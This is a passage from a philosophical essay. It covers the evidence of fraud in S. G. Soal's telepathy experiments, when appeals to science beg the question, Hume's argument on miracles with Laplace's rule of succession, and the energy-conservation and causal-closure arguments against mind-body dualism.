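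Price sided with Rhine against Meehl and Scriven on the question of incompatibility. Rhine wrote of a "head-on collision" between parapsychology and the mechanistic theory of man, and thought this was why his findings mattered. But he did not accept the theory, which he said had never been confirmed by experiment as a universal law. In his view, physical scientists had found physical explanations adequate in their own fields and had got into the habit of expecting them everywhere. He held that one well-established exception would refute the theory.

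Price could not persuade Rhine by showing that ESP conflicts with the mechanistic theory, because Rhine had been saying so for years. Rhine had no reason to grant that the theory holds everywhere unless he already agreed that ESP never happens. But he could have granted that people nearly always learn each other's thoughts by ordinary means. That premise supports low prior odds for ESP, as the record of falling bodies does for the levitation, but evidence could still show that ESP occurs.

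### How the evidence against Soal came out

Soal's critics made slow progress because the original Shackleton sheets were missing. In 1956, when an American psychologist asked to see one, Soal said he had lost them on a train. The copies posted to Broad survived.

In 1960 the Society for Psychical Research published an accusation that Gretl Albert, one of the agents, had made during the experiments. She told Goldney that she had seen Soal changing 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, the Society published the accusation about eighteen years after she reported it. Scott says that Soal had threatened a libel action to prevent publication. In 1971 R. G. Medhurst used a computer to look for Soal's digits in the table of logarithms that Soal said he had used for most of them, and concluded that they had not come from there.

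A year later Price apologised in a short letter, *Apology to Rhine and Soal* (Price, 1972). He said that correspondence with Rhine had convinced him that he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine, and that he suspected he had been similarly unfair to Soal. He gave no reason for changing his mind about Soal, and the evidence against Soal was by then considerably stronger than when Price had accused him.

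Christopher Scott and P. Haskell then tested Albert's story against the surviving copies. In three of the 40 sittings, including the one where Albert said she saw digits being altered, they found the pattern that changing 1s into 4s and 5s would leave. Such changes could account for all of Shackleton's success in those three sittings. Most parapsychologists who commented still defended Soal.

Markwick's discovery in 1978 changed most of their minds. She found that some target lists repeated stretches of digits from other runs. The repetition was harmless in itself, but some stretches had extra digits inserted, and Shackleton had guessed nearly all of those digits correctly. Real telepathy would not explain this. If he could guess right one time in four, and somebody had inserted ten digits for innocent reasons, the chance that he would have guessed all ten correctly is 0.25 to the power of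 10, or about one in a million. If Soal inserted digits to match guesses that Shackleton had already made, we would expect the hits.

Soal needed to insert very few digits. At a success rate of about 25 per cent, a run of 25 guesses has little more than one hit above the five expected by chance, so one or two false hits could supply the whole surplus. But Markwick could detect the insertions only where she had another copy of the same stretch of digits to compare. Garton, in *Soal's Target Digits* (2010), counts 13 affected runs out of 529 in the Shackleton experiments. In 1985 Markwick called the evidence of fraud "virtually conclusive" for some runs in two sittings and only suggestive for runs in six others. Nobody has shown directly that all of Shackleton's scores would fall to chance without inserted digits.

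Garton also asks how Soal could have cheated. According to the published account, Soal had no access to the target sheets during the experiment, and other people did the scoring. Garton searched the table of logarithms again for 30 target lists, most of which Markwick had marked as suspect. Eight-digit stretches of the lists matched the table more often than random digits did, and about 25 per cent of the matches began in the first ninth of the entries, where someone drawing up a list would probably start. Medhurst may therefore have been wrong, and Soal may have prepared his lists as he said. This doesn't clear him, because he could have altered an honestly prepared list afterwards.

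West and Markwick later found more evidence in the Stewart records. Most of the surviving sheets were copies that Soal had made in the 1950s. Some carried crude imitations of witnesses' signatures, and Bateman said that his own signature on one was forged. Soal had sometimes begun to write the date as 1950 instead of a year in the 1940s. On the few original score sheets, some of the digits that produced hits differed from the others in ink or alignment. Markwick suggests that Soal left certain target digits faint or easy to change, and during the session swapped Stewart's guess sheet for a false one with guesses that matched the altered targets. Psi Encyclopedia calls this explanation likely but not established, and it would answer part of Garton's question. The sheets from four sessions with Stewart in Antwerp and the agents in London look genuine, but they prove nothing, because Stewart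 posted her guesses to Soal, who could have steamed the envelopes open before taking them to Bateman.

### Whether Price was right for good reasons

Price's article suggests that somebody probably faked Soal's data and that science rules out telepathy. The records strongly support the first conclusion. They are conclusive evidence of faking in some runs and leave no reason to trust the rest.

Soal's fraud doesn't show that science rules telepathy out, because a man can invent evidence for something that is true. Someone whose odds for telepathy had risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 because of Soal's experiments should go back to 1 in 10,000, but has no reason to go lower. The fraud may also weaken other evidence. Scott argues that every other ESP experiment had looser controls than Soal's, and that believers who simply cite different ones have learned nothing. Anyone who now thinks parapsychologists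 are more likely to cheat must also give less weight to any single experiment, since the chance of fraud limits its likelihood ratio, but this isn't evidence against telepathy.

Price was right about Soal, but that doesn't show he reasoned well, since anyone who attributes every result that conflicts with accepted science to fraud will be right whenever there is fraud. By the same reasoning he accused Rhine, to whom he later apologised. He would also have had to accuse Michelson and Morley, and the OPERA physicists, whose neutrinos seemed faster than light because of a badly connected cable.

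Part of the argument was good, and would have been good even if Soal had turned out to be honest. In 1955 a reader had strong evidence that people normally learn each other's thoughts only by ordinary means, and knew that some experimenters cheat. Luck could not explain Soal's scores. It was therefore reasonable to think deception or error more probable than telepathy, as Jaynes did. Concluding that Soal had committed fraud also required showing that honest error was less probable than fraud, and Price argued for this by pointing to the care Soal had taken. Before accusing Soal by name in print, one also had to consider the harm a false accusation could do.

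Anyone could check Markwick's evidence by counting the inserted digits and seeing how many were hits, whether they accepted ESP or thought it absurd. That is why she persuaded parapsychologists whom Price had only angered, although many of them still believed in ESP and some thought part of the Shackleton data might be genuine.

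## Testing an appeal to science for circularity: the case of miracles

Markwick's evidence against Soal convinced many believers in telepathy, but George Price's appeal to science did not convince Rhine. A sceptic who cites science against a disputed claim therefore needs a way to tell which premises an opponent has reason to accept. Miracles are a good case for developing such a method because David Hume's argument against them relies on the laws of nature, and critics have long accused it of circularity.

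### What begging the question is

Douglas Walton's 1988 article *Burden Of Proof* explains begging the question in terms of the burden of proof. Someone who must prove a thesis begs the question by asking the opponent to grant it, so that the thesis is "begged for" instead of proved. Walton doesn't condemn all circles. An economist who says that rising wages push up prices and rising prices push up wages has described a circle that may well exist. But assuming what one must prove is always a fault, even if the argument is logically valid. Walton (1991) later described begging the question as a tactic for evading a burden of proof, in which the circle prevents the opponent from asking legitimate critical questions.

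On this account, a sceptic who says that levitation is impossible begs the question by merely asking the woman to grant it, because anyone who asserts something takes on the burden of supporting it. But the account does little to help us recognise a premise that contains the conclusion in other words. To recognise one, we have to look at people's reasons for believing it.

*Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) compares two views of when an argument commits this fallacy. On the objective account, which John Biro developed, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion. Suppose people know that they live either in a world where God makes their perceptions trustworthy or in one where a demon corrupts them. If one of them argues that God exists because they clearly perceive that he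 does, the argument begs the question, because they could trust that perception only if they already knew that God existed.

The subjective account, which David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong developed, concerns a particular person's reasons. In Sinnott-Armstrong's version, an argument begs the question if someone's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reasons for the conclusion. Suppose a man argues that Jones is a bachelor because Jones has never married. If he learned this from the municipal registers, the argument is good. But if he guessed from Jones's appearance that Jones was a bachelor, inferred that Jones had never married, and then forgot the guess, the same argument is circular. Ritola thinks we need both accounts, since some premises could never support a given conclusion, whoever used them.

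In a dispute, the listener's reasons matter too. Sanford's *Begging the Question* notes that people who accuse an argument of begging the question usually have in mind the beliefs of the person it is addressed to. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) gives the example of a man who believes that Smith is in neither the dining hall nor the library. A friend tells him that Smith is in one or the other and isn't in the library, so he is in the dining hall. The man would accept that Smith is in one of the two rooms only if he already accepted that Smith was in the dining hall. A porter who had just seen Smith enter a building with only those two rooms would have a separate reason to accept that premise, so the same argument would be a good one to give the porter.

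The claim that unsupported bodies never rise fails against the woman for the same reason. But she can't make an argument circular just by rejecting one of its premises. She may be so sure of the levitation that she refuses to believe the camera was working, but if somebody tested it that morning, she has a reason to believe it was working whatever she thinks about the levitation.

### Hume's argument and the charge against it

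Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, calls Hume's argument one of the most famous in philosophy and says that its meaning and merits remain highly controversial. Hume begins *Of Miracles* (first published 1748; 1910 edition) with how experience supports beliefs about matters of fact. If something has happened in a hundred cases and failed to happen in fifty, we should expect it only hesitantly, but if it has failed only once in about a hundred cases, we can be fairly confident. Our trust in witnesses also rests on experience, because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something rare, our experience of witnesses therefore supports the report, and our experience of the world counts against it.

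A miracle is the extreme case of an extraordinary claim. Hume defines it as a violation of the laws of nature, which he says "firm and unalterable experience" has established. He argues that nobody in any age or country has observed a dead man come back to life, and that if people had, they would not call it a miracle. He concludes that there must be "a uniform experience against every miraculous event", and that this uniform experience amounts to a proof. By his maxim, testimony could overcome this proof only by being a stronger one.

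In the second half of the essay, Hume argues that testimony has never been that strong. He says that no miracle has had enough witnesses who were educated, honest and had a reputation to lose. He also says that people enjoy wonder and love to pass on news, and he compares miracle stories to village gossip, in which neighbours match a young man and woman who have met only twice. He adds that such stories come mostly from "ignorant and barbarous nations", and that the miracles of rival religions discredit one another.

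C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, objected that Hume's argument is circular. *Lewis on miracles*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains the objection. Hume says that the dead always stay dead. But some people have reported otherwise, so he can know that experience is uniform only if he knows that their reports are false. His reason for thinking them false is that uniform experience counts against them, so his premise depends on his conclusion.

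Andrew Lang, a Scottish writer on folklore and psychical research, had made a similar charge half a century earlier in *Science and 'Miracles'*. Lang wrote that a law of nature, for Hume, was a uniformity of "such experience as he will deign to admit". In Lang's summary, a miracle is contrary to universal experience and no event is contrary to universal experience, so no event is a miracle. We can't use an argument of this kind to find out whether the man at the prayer meeting rose. If he did, experience against such an event was never universal, which only means that his rising doesn't fit Hume's definition of a miracle.

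One of Hume's own examples makes the charge of circularity harder to dismiss. In the early eighteenth century, people reported many cures at the Paris tomb of the Abbé Pâris, a member of the Jansenist movement in the Catholic Church. Hume admitted that many of the cures "were immediately proved upon the spot", before honest judges and in a learned age, and that the Jesuits, who opposed the Jansenists, had never been able to clearly refute them. This comes close to the kind of testimony that Hume said no miracle had ever had. His only objection was "the absolute impossibility or miraculous nature of the events".

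According to Lang, French doctors later accepted that such cures had happened. One patient, Mlle Coirin, fell from her horse in 1716. Her doctors diagnosed cancer of the left breast, and her left side became paralysed. In August 1731 she put on a shift that had touched the tomb, and by early September she could go out for a drive. The neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot attributed her whole illness to hysteria and her recovery to the shift's effect on her mind.

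Charcot worked from records more than 150 years old, so his diagnosis is weak evidence of what was wrong with her. But if he was right, the witnesses described her recovery correctly, and Hume rejected true testimony because he mistook something unexplained for something impossible. Lang also blamed Hume for praising an official who declined to examine the cures, since an inquiry would have left better records. None of this makes the recovery a miracle, since Charcot explained it by natural causes.

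### Whether the argument needs uniform experience

The charge of circularity is correct if "uniform experience" means the experience of everyone who has ever lived, because that includes the people who say they saw miracles. The sceptic can avoid the circularity by claiming only that miracles are very improbable. Pigliucci and Boudry think it uncharitable to read Hume as saying that miracles are impossible, when he could mean this weaker claim. Hume did allow that testimony might prove a violation of the usual course of nature, such as eight days of darkness, but never one that could be the foundation of a religion.

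To call a miracle very improbable, the sceptic needs to assume only that miracles are very rare. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 people in history really have levitated, once each. If about 100 billion people have lived, that is one person in 100 million. The woman may say that levitation happens only to the exceptionally devout. If there have been 10 million such people, one in 10,000 of them levitated. If each attended 1,000 prayer meetings and levitations happen only there, the chance that an exceptionally devout man will levitate at any particular meeting is 1 in 10 million, so the sceptic still starts with long odds against this levitation.

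Lewis thought it useless to appeal to experience before settling the philosophical question of whether anything exists besides nature. An article on Internet Infidels replies that we can judge an alleged miracle improbable without settling that question, because many alleged miracles have turned out to have natural causes. A Christian can accept that record. For example, Larmer, who defends belief in miracles, quotes Lewis making fun of a story about a nun who found her second-best thimble with the help of St Anthony.

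If the sceptic counts the disputed reports among the occasions when nobody rose from the dead, he assumes that they are false, and the woman makes the opposite assumption if she counts them among the occasions when somebody did. To avoid assuming the answer, they can leave these reports out when they estimate the prior odds, then treat each one as evidence and ask how probable it would be if nobody had risen.

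The philosopher Keith Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, defends Hume differently, arguing that Hume meant only to show that unbelief is rational, not that belief is irrational. Such an argument needs only premises that the unbeliever has reason to accept, so it can succeed even if the woman would be right to reject one of them. In his lecture slides, *Hume's Miracle Maxim* (2017), Millican also denies that the argument begs the question, though he thinks the maxim itself is flawed. But neither defence covers Hume's advice that sensible people should reject a miracle ascribed to a new religion "without farther examination". Someone with little time may reasonably decline to investigate, but doing so produces no evidence that the report is false.

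Lewis's other argument came from Hume's doubts about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Pomona College asks how Hume could deny that we have any reason to believe in the uniformity of nature and also claim that we have more evidence for it than for any miracle. This may be a problem for Hume, but it doesn't help the woman, who relies on induction herself when she trusts her eyes because they have usually been right. If nobody may use induction, she has no more reason to believe her report than the sceptic has to doubt it. Since both depend on induction, the sceptic doesn't beg the question against her by using it.

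### What an unbroken record can support

By Laplace's rule of succession, a million falls of lead leave about a 1 in a million chance that the next piece won't fall. To see where the rule comes from, let x be the unknown chance that a body stays on the ground in any one case, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. For a given x, the probability that n bodies in a row stay down is xⁿ. The average of xⁿ over all values of x is 1/(n + 1), and for n + 1 bodies in a row the average is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the probability of n + 1 bodies staying down by the probability of n doing so gives:

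P(the next body stays down) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

P(the next body is an exception) = 1/(n + 2)

The chance of an exception next time is 1 in 10 after eight uniform cases, 1 in 100 after 98, and about 1 in 10 billion after 10 billion. It never reaches zero, so by this rule no record, however long, can show that an exception is impossible.

The rule assumes that the chance x is the same in every case. The woman denies this, because she thinks that God acted on the man at the prayer meeting. Let c be the probability that his case is of a special kind to which the record of ordinary bodies doesn't apply, and let s be the chance of a levitation in a case of that kind. The chance that he rose, before we count her testimony, is then:

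(1 − c)/(n + 2) + c × s

If n is 10 billion, c is 1 in 100 and s is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from c × s. Observing another 10 billion people who stay on the floor would hardly change it. A sceptic who says that the chance is 1 in 10 billion has therefore set c at zero. This builds into the induction the disputed assumption that the reported case was like all the others.

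Hume noticed the same difficulty when he discussed frost. He thought an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of it "reasoned justly". But he added in a note that the people of Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, and so couldn't be sure what would happen to it there. Similarly, the woman can argue that experience of ordinary places doesn't show what happens at prayer meetings.

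But people have a great deal of experience of prayer meetings. If the woman had been to 500 and never seen anyone rise, Laplace's rule would put the chance of a levitation at the next one at 1 in 502. The experience of all the world's worshippers would make it far smaller. She could reply that the relevant cases are those in which God wills a man to rise. If God is almighty, everyone in that class does rise. But the sceptic has no reason to put this man in it without already believing her, so now she is begging the question. To avoid this, they should compare the case with others of a kind that both can recognise beforehand, such as meetings of this congregation or meetings that this man attended.

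Belief in God doesn't settle how large c × s is. Hume argued that a miracle does not become "a whit more probable" because the being said to have caused it is almighty, since we can learn how such a being acts only from our experience of the usual course of nature. Hume's argument goes too far if a believer has other good evidence about what God intends. But even someone who is certain that God exists has to estimate how often God lifts people off the floor, and a believer who has watched thousands of people pray will probably estimate that it hardly ever happens.

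### Laws and interference

The sceptic may say that science consists of laws as well as records of what has happened. J. L. Mackie, an atheist philosopher, held in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) that laws of nature describe how the world works when nothing outside it interferes. On this view, a miracle is an interference from outside, and the laws don't rule it out.

Larmer uses a billiard table to make a similar point. To predict where the balls will go, one needs to know where they started and how the cue struck them, as well as Newton's laws. If something else disturbs the table, such as a player picking up a ball, the prediction fails, but no law is broken. Larmer quotes the philosopher William Alston, who held that the laws of nature don't imply that God never intervenes.

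So the law of gravity alone doesn't allow the sceptic to conclude that the man stayed on the floor. The sceptic also needs the premise that nothing lifted him, which doesn't follow from the law. Conservation of energy doesn't supply that premise either, because physicists apply that law to systems on which nothing outside acts.

Larmer concludes that the evidence for the laws of nature doesn't count against miracles, and that the sceptic therefore bears the burden of explaining why he rejects the reports. But the observations that support the laws also show how often something interferes with nature. If interference were common, experiments would give scattered results, and physicists could hardly have found the laws. Someone who says that an invisible hand moved a billiard ball doesn't contradict Newton, but we would still doubt the story, because billiard players have never had to allow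 for invisible hands. Calling the levitation an intervention changes its supposed cause but doesn't make such events any less rare.

Mackie agreed with sceptics on this point. He argued that a person who claims a miracle has to show both that the event happened and that nature alone would not have produced it. Evidence for the second, he said, makes the first harder to believe. If Charcot was right about Mlle Coirin, for example, she did recover, but his natural explanation removes the reason for calling her recovery a miracle.

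Evidence can show that interference is rare or absent in a particular setting, though no study could show that nothing ever interferes anywhere. Investigators could check halls for wires and then film many prayer meetings. They could also compare how often sick people recover when strangers pray for them and when nobody does, without telling the patients or their doctors who is in which group. A believer could accept the results, because interference might have shown up in them. Each uneventful meeting on film would lower the estimated chance of a levitation at the next one, roughly as Laplace's rule describes. If the believer answers that God avoids tests, the results count for less, but only to the extent that this was probable before the tests began.

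### A procedure, and three appeals to science

A sceptic can test an appeal to science in three steps:

1. Write out the appeal as premises and a conclusion, including the premises that people usually leave unstated.
2. Remove every premise that the opponent rejects only because of the disputed claim, unless a person who was undecided about that claim would have reason to accept it.
3. Work out what probability the remaining premises give the conclusion, and claim no more than that.

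Without the exception in the second step, the woman could remove any evidence against her. If she rejects "The camera was working" only because the film shows nobody rising, the premise should stay, since an undecided person who knew about the morning's test would accept it. If she rejects it because the camera had already broken down twice that week, she and the sceptic have an ordinary disagreement, which they can settle by examining the camera.

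#### "Impossible by the laws of nature"

This appeal has two premises. The first is that a body stays on the floor if nothing lifts it, and the second is that nothing lifted the man. The woman accepts the first. She rejects the second only because she thinks God lifted him, but an undecided person couldn't learn from physics that nothing did. The procedure therefore removes the second premise, and nothing about the man follows from the first alone.

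The sceptic might state the law more strongly, as "No human body ever rises without physical support". The woman then rejects the law itself. The sceptic can know that it has no exceptions only by knowing that her report is false, which leads back to Lewis's circle. Deming describes the laws of nature as generalisations from the evidence so far, and we never have all the data. Physicists treated Newton's mechanics as accurate for more than two centuries before they found that it breaks down near the speed of light.

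The sceptic can still cite the record of bodies that have stayed on the ground. The woman can accept that record, which makes the levitation very improbable but not impossible.

#### "Never reliably observed"

The premises here are that no reliable observer has recorded a levitation and that, if levitations happened, a reliable observer would have recorded one by now. The argument is circular if the sceptic calls witnesses unreliable because they report levitations. It is then true by definition that no reliable witness has reported one, and the woman has no reason to be persuaded. Hume came close to this circularity when he described the witnesses that a miracle would need and then rejected the Pâris cures, whose witnesses nearly fitted the description. To avoid it, the parties should agree on what makes an observation reliable before they look at what the observers reported.

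The American magician James Randi, and later his foundation, offered a prize that eventually reached a million dollars to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal or supernatural power under proper observing conditions. According to Internet Infidels, nobody passed the preliminary test between 1964 and 2015, though the organization concedes that this doesn't show that every such claim is false.

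How much these failures show depends on how common the powers are supposed to be. Suppose 1,000 people took the test and anyone with a real power had an 80 per cent chance of passing. If one applicant in 100 had a real power, the chance that nobody would pass is 0.992 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 3,000. If only one in 10,000 had a real power, that chance is about 92 per cent. The failures are therefore strong evidence against common powers and hardly any evidence against very rare ones. They also count more against dowsers, who say they can find water whenever asked, than against the woman, who doesn't say that the man can rise at will.

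A past lack of evidence can't be a reason to throw out new evidence. Larmer imagines someone who concludes that a wood has no rabbits because nobody has found any sign of them, and who then rejects a report of rabbit tracks because the wood has no rabbits. If people had searched the wood thoroughly, this person could fairly start with low odds that rabbits live there and ask whether somebody had faked the tracks, but would still have to count the tracks as evidence.

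#### "Reports of this kind have usually proved false"

The premises of this appeal are that investigators have found most earlier reports of levitation to be false and that the woman's report resembles them. An undecided person can check both, and the woman can accept that most reports are false while believing her own. Many believers already have a reason to accept that most are false because, as Hume pointed out, people who take miracles as proof of one religion must doubt the miracles that support its rivals. Lang replied that this argument has no force for people who regard such events as unexplained phenomena and not as proofs of a creed. Those people will need to see the results of investigations.

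Larmer argues that critics may not simply assume that most miracle reports have turned out to be fraudulent, and he is right that they need a count. Suppose investigators have examined 300 reports of levitation, shown 200 to be false and left the other 100 unsettled. If we leave out the unsettled reports, Laplace's rule gives the next report a 1 in 202 chance of being true, or about 0.5 per cent. If all 100 unsettled reports were true, a more general form of the rule would give 101 in 302, or about 33 per cent.

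Neither side can use its own view of levitation to decide how to count the unsettled reports. Leaving them out is fair only if they are like the settled ones, and the best way to find out is to investigate a random sample of them more thoroughly. The investigators must also say what they mean by "false", because a report may be right about an event and wrong about its cause, as Mlle Coirin's may have been.

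The figure of 1 in 202 is the proportion of levitation reports that are true, so it already reflects both the rarity of levitations and the woman's testimony. She and the sceptic should adjust it only for evidence that sets her report apart from the others. A film that was 1,000 times as probable if the man rose as if he didn't would change the odds from 201 to 1 against her report to about 5 to 1 in its favour. If she had no evidence of a kind that false reports usually lack, the odds would stay at 201 to 1 against.

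## Applying the test to the mind and the body

Many people who would doubt that God lifted a man off the floor at a prayer meeting believe that their own immaterial minds lift their arms. This view, interactionist dualism, holds that the mind is not physical and that it causes some of what the body does. Critics often say that science rules it out, usually citing the conservation of energy.

### The objection from the conservation of energy

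Leibniz made an early version of this objection in the 1690s. Descartes had thought that the total amount of motion in the world, measured by size and speed, stays the same, which would leave a mind free to change the direction of a moving particle. Leibniz pointed out that direction is conserved too. Three centuries later, Daniel Dennett wrote that the conflict with energy conservation was widely regarded as "the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, give the argument in roughly this form:

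1. If immaterial minds acted on brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains.
3. Therefore immaterial minds do not act on brains.

The argument is about brains because cosmologists doubt that the universe as a whole has a definite total energy. A brain's energy changes constantly, as blood brings in sugar and carries away heat. Conservation of energy in a brain therefore means that the amount inside changes only by what flows in or out. Cucu and Pitts compare this to the number of people in a room, which changes only when somebody goes through the door.

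Some dualists accept that energy is conserved in brains and try to show that a mind could act without violating this conservation. One proposal is that the mind takes energy from one place and makes it appear in another. But the energy would then skip the space between, which local conservation of energy forbids. W. D. Hart suggested that the mind has its own energy, which it can exchange with the brain. Cucu and Pitts reply that this makes no sense unless someone can say, for instance, what change in a belief would balance the motion of a one-gram weight. E. J. Lowe suggested that the mind slightly alters constants of physics, such as the charge on the electron. This fails because energy is conserved only while those constants stay the same.

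### Why conservation is conditional

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that the energy of a system is conserved if the laws governing it do not change over time. Her theorem covers the kind of theories physicists use for the basic forces.

Gravity shows why the condition matters. Near the Earth's surface, the energy needed to lift an object is its mass × the strength of gravity × the height. If the strength of gravity is 9.8, lifting a one-kilogram ball by two metres takes 19.6 joules, and the ball releases 19.6 joules when it falls. If the strength of gravity rose to 10.8 overnight, someone who lifted the ball on Monday and dropped it on Tuesday would put in 19.6 joules and get back 21.6, and the extra two joules would have no source.

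Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, uses gravity that varies with time as a simple model of a mind acting on matter. If m is the mass of the ball, z its height and g the strength of gravity, then:

rate of change of energy = m × z × rate of change of g

When g is constant, the right-hand side is zero and energy is conserved. When g changes, it is not.

Noether also proved the converse, that if energy is conserved, the laws do not change over time. A mind that acts on a brain at some times and not others, such as when its owner decides to wave, makes that brain behave differently at different times. Energy therefore can't be exactly conserved in that brain while the mind is acting, though it would still be conserved in refrigerators and stars. So the first premise of the objection is true, at least in classical physics.

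Physicists often study systems that are pushed from outside. A child on a swing gains energy with every push, and nobody says that a law has been broken. This fits Mackie's view that the laws describe what happens when nothing interferes. But physicists can account for the child's extra energy by including the person who pushed. They couldn't do this for an immaterial mind, because in Pitts's model it exerts a force without having any energy to lose. Some energy would appear from nothing, which is strange, but Noether's theorem doesn't exclude it because the theorem covers only systems whose laws don't vary.

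### Whether the objection begs the question

Averill and Keating argued in 1981 that a system conserves energy and momentum only if no external force acts on it. Since dualists say that the mind exerts such a force on the brain, a failure of conservation there would break no law. Pitts considers this the best earlier reply and strengthens it with the converse of Noether's theorem. If energy is exactly conserved in brains, the laws governing brains never vary, so no mind acts on brains intermittently. The second premise is therefore almost equivalent to the conclusion.

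Dualists will reject the second premise because they are dualists, so under the test it can stay only if an undecided person would have reason to accept it. Noether's theorem gives that person no reason, because it applies only if nothing is acting on the brain from outside. Experiments might give one, but *The law of conservation of mass and energy is unwarranted* (2007) objects that they show only that energy is conserved when physical things act on one another. Pitts makes a similar point about Descartes, who thought that the body was a machine except where the soul acted on the brain, and so would have expected energy to be conserved in elbows and stomachs. Finding that it is conserved there is equally probable on his view and his critics', so it doesn't favour either.

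*Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* (1997) argues that either energy is conserved by definition, in which case nothing a mind did could threaten the law, or the law depends on the causal closure of the physical, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Interactionists deny causal closure.

A critic could reply that dualists may not exempt brains from a law whenever it suits them. Cucu and Pitts agree that it would be unreasonable to believe that energy is conserved everywhere except on Venus, but they think brains are different because philosophers have given serious arguments that minds act on bodies. If so, the charge that the conservation objection is circular is only as strong as those arguments. Someone who had examined them all and found them worthless would have as much reason to expect conservation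 in brains as on Venus, but would hardly need the conservation objection to reject dualism.

The philosopher Mario Bunge feared that if dualism were true, "physics, chemistry, biology, and economics would collapse". That depends on how much energy minds create. A nerve cell fires when tiny gates in its membrane, called sodium channels, let charged particles through, and opening one takes very roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A mind that opened a million channels every second would add 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per second to a brain that uses about 20 joules per second. That is one part in 100 trillion, too little for chemists or economists to notice. For the same reason, nobody could refute dualism by measuring the food people eat and the heat they give off.

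### What general relativity changes

Some dualists have tried to answer the energy conservation objection with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Most physicists think that the energy of gravity has no definite location. Robin Collins's *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism* concludes that there is no exact law of local conservation for a mind to break.

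*General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (Pitts, 2019) argues that general relativity makes it harder for dualists to defend the view that minds act on bodies. In earlier theories, physicists could add any outside influence to the equations, and energy would not be conserved where it acted. Einstein's equations come with four extra conditions, the generalized Bianchi identities, which must hold at every place and time. In the simplest case, a mind's influence is a single number at each place and time, and the conditions force this number to be the same everywhere and at all times. Since human minds don't act on the Moon, the number must be zero there, so it is also zero in the brain.

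An influence made up of two, three or four such numbers seems to do no better. With five or more, there are more numbers than conditions, and Pitts thinks a mind could probably act as it liked. He admits this way of counting is crude.

An undecided person has good reason to accept general relativity, and Pitts's argument doesn't obviously assume that minds are powerless. But the argument also depends on the premise that a mind's influence is simple, and nobody has evidence about that. Without this premise, the argument shows only that any influence minds have isn't of the simplest kinds. Pitts suggests that the result matters most to people who believe in souls but not in God, because God could have given souls a complex enough influence, whereas evolution might not have.

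### Papineau's case for causal closure

A better argument from science relies on what physiologists have found inside living bodies. The philosopher David Papineau has done most to develop it. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every physical event has a complete physical cause, or one that fixes its chance of happening.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
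3. Those effects do not all have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore mental events are physical.

The third premise is there because an event can have two causes, each sufficient on its own. A man might be shot and struck by lightning at the same moment, when either would have killed him. That happens occasionally by chance, but it would be very odd if it happened every time anyone moved an arm.

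The first premise is causal closure, with an allowance for the randomness of quantum events. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau (2005) argues that conservation laws don't establish closure. Newton's followers accepted magnetic and chemical forces, as well as mental forces that existed only in beings with minds. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists concluded that every force must store any kinetic energy it takes away. Papineau says mental forces could still have met this condition. Pitts replies that a force acting only at certain times and places could not, though Papineau may still be right about what Victorian scientists believed.

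According to Papineau, the evidence that changed scientists' minds came mostly from physiology and molecular biology. Researchers learned a great deal about how cells work, including brain cells, and found no sign of forces other than the familiar physical and chemical ones. In *The Problem of Consciousness* he dates the change to the middle of the twentieth century, when scientists came to understand the electrical and chemical workings of neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on naturalism gives a similar history to answer the complaint that naturalists simply decide to believe that only natural things exist.

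Montero and Papineau (2005) argue in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism* that if distinctively mental forces existed, we would expect physiologists to have come across them. Extensive research has not found any, so there are probably none. A dualist can accept both premises, and an undecided person can check the second by reading the research. The argument therefore passes the test that the objection from energy conservation fails. Its conclusion is only probable, however, and Montero and Papineau call the inference a fallible induction.

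Montero and Papineau use "physical" to mean "not distinctively mental". If the word instead meant whatever physicists eventually recognise, any mental force they discovered would count as physical, and causal closure could never be false.

The argument could still become circular in practice. Montero and Papineau admit that physiologists haven't identified all the causes of bodily movement. If a researcher records every untraced cause as "physical but unknown", no research could reveal a mental one. Only cases in which somebody has traced the cause should therefore count as evidence for closure.

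### How closely anyone has looked

Montero and Papineau point out that if you only go into your cellar in the daytime, never having seen bats there is poor evidence that there are none. As with the camera at the prayer meeting, the weight of a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed.

Suppose that a special force acted throughout living tissue, as vitalists believed, and that physiologists had a 99 per cent chance of finding it by now. Their failure to find it divides the odds that it exists by 100. A mind that only occasionally affects a few brain cells would be much harder to detect. If physiologists had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting it, their failure multiplies the odds by 0.8, so a dualist who began 50 per cent confident would still be 44 per cent confident.

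But dualists who say that the mind's influence is slight may be making an excuse after the event. Before the research began, a dualist might have thought it 70 per cent likely that the influence was strong, with a 95 per cent chance that physiologists would find it, and 30 per cent likely that it was slight, with a 20 per cent chance that they would. If dualism is true, the chance of finding nothing would then be 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.275. This dualist's confidence should fall from 50 per cent to about 22. These figures are invented, but they show that the evidence can be much stronger for someone who once expected the mind to do a lot than for someone who never did.

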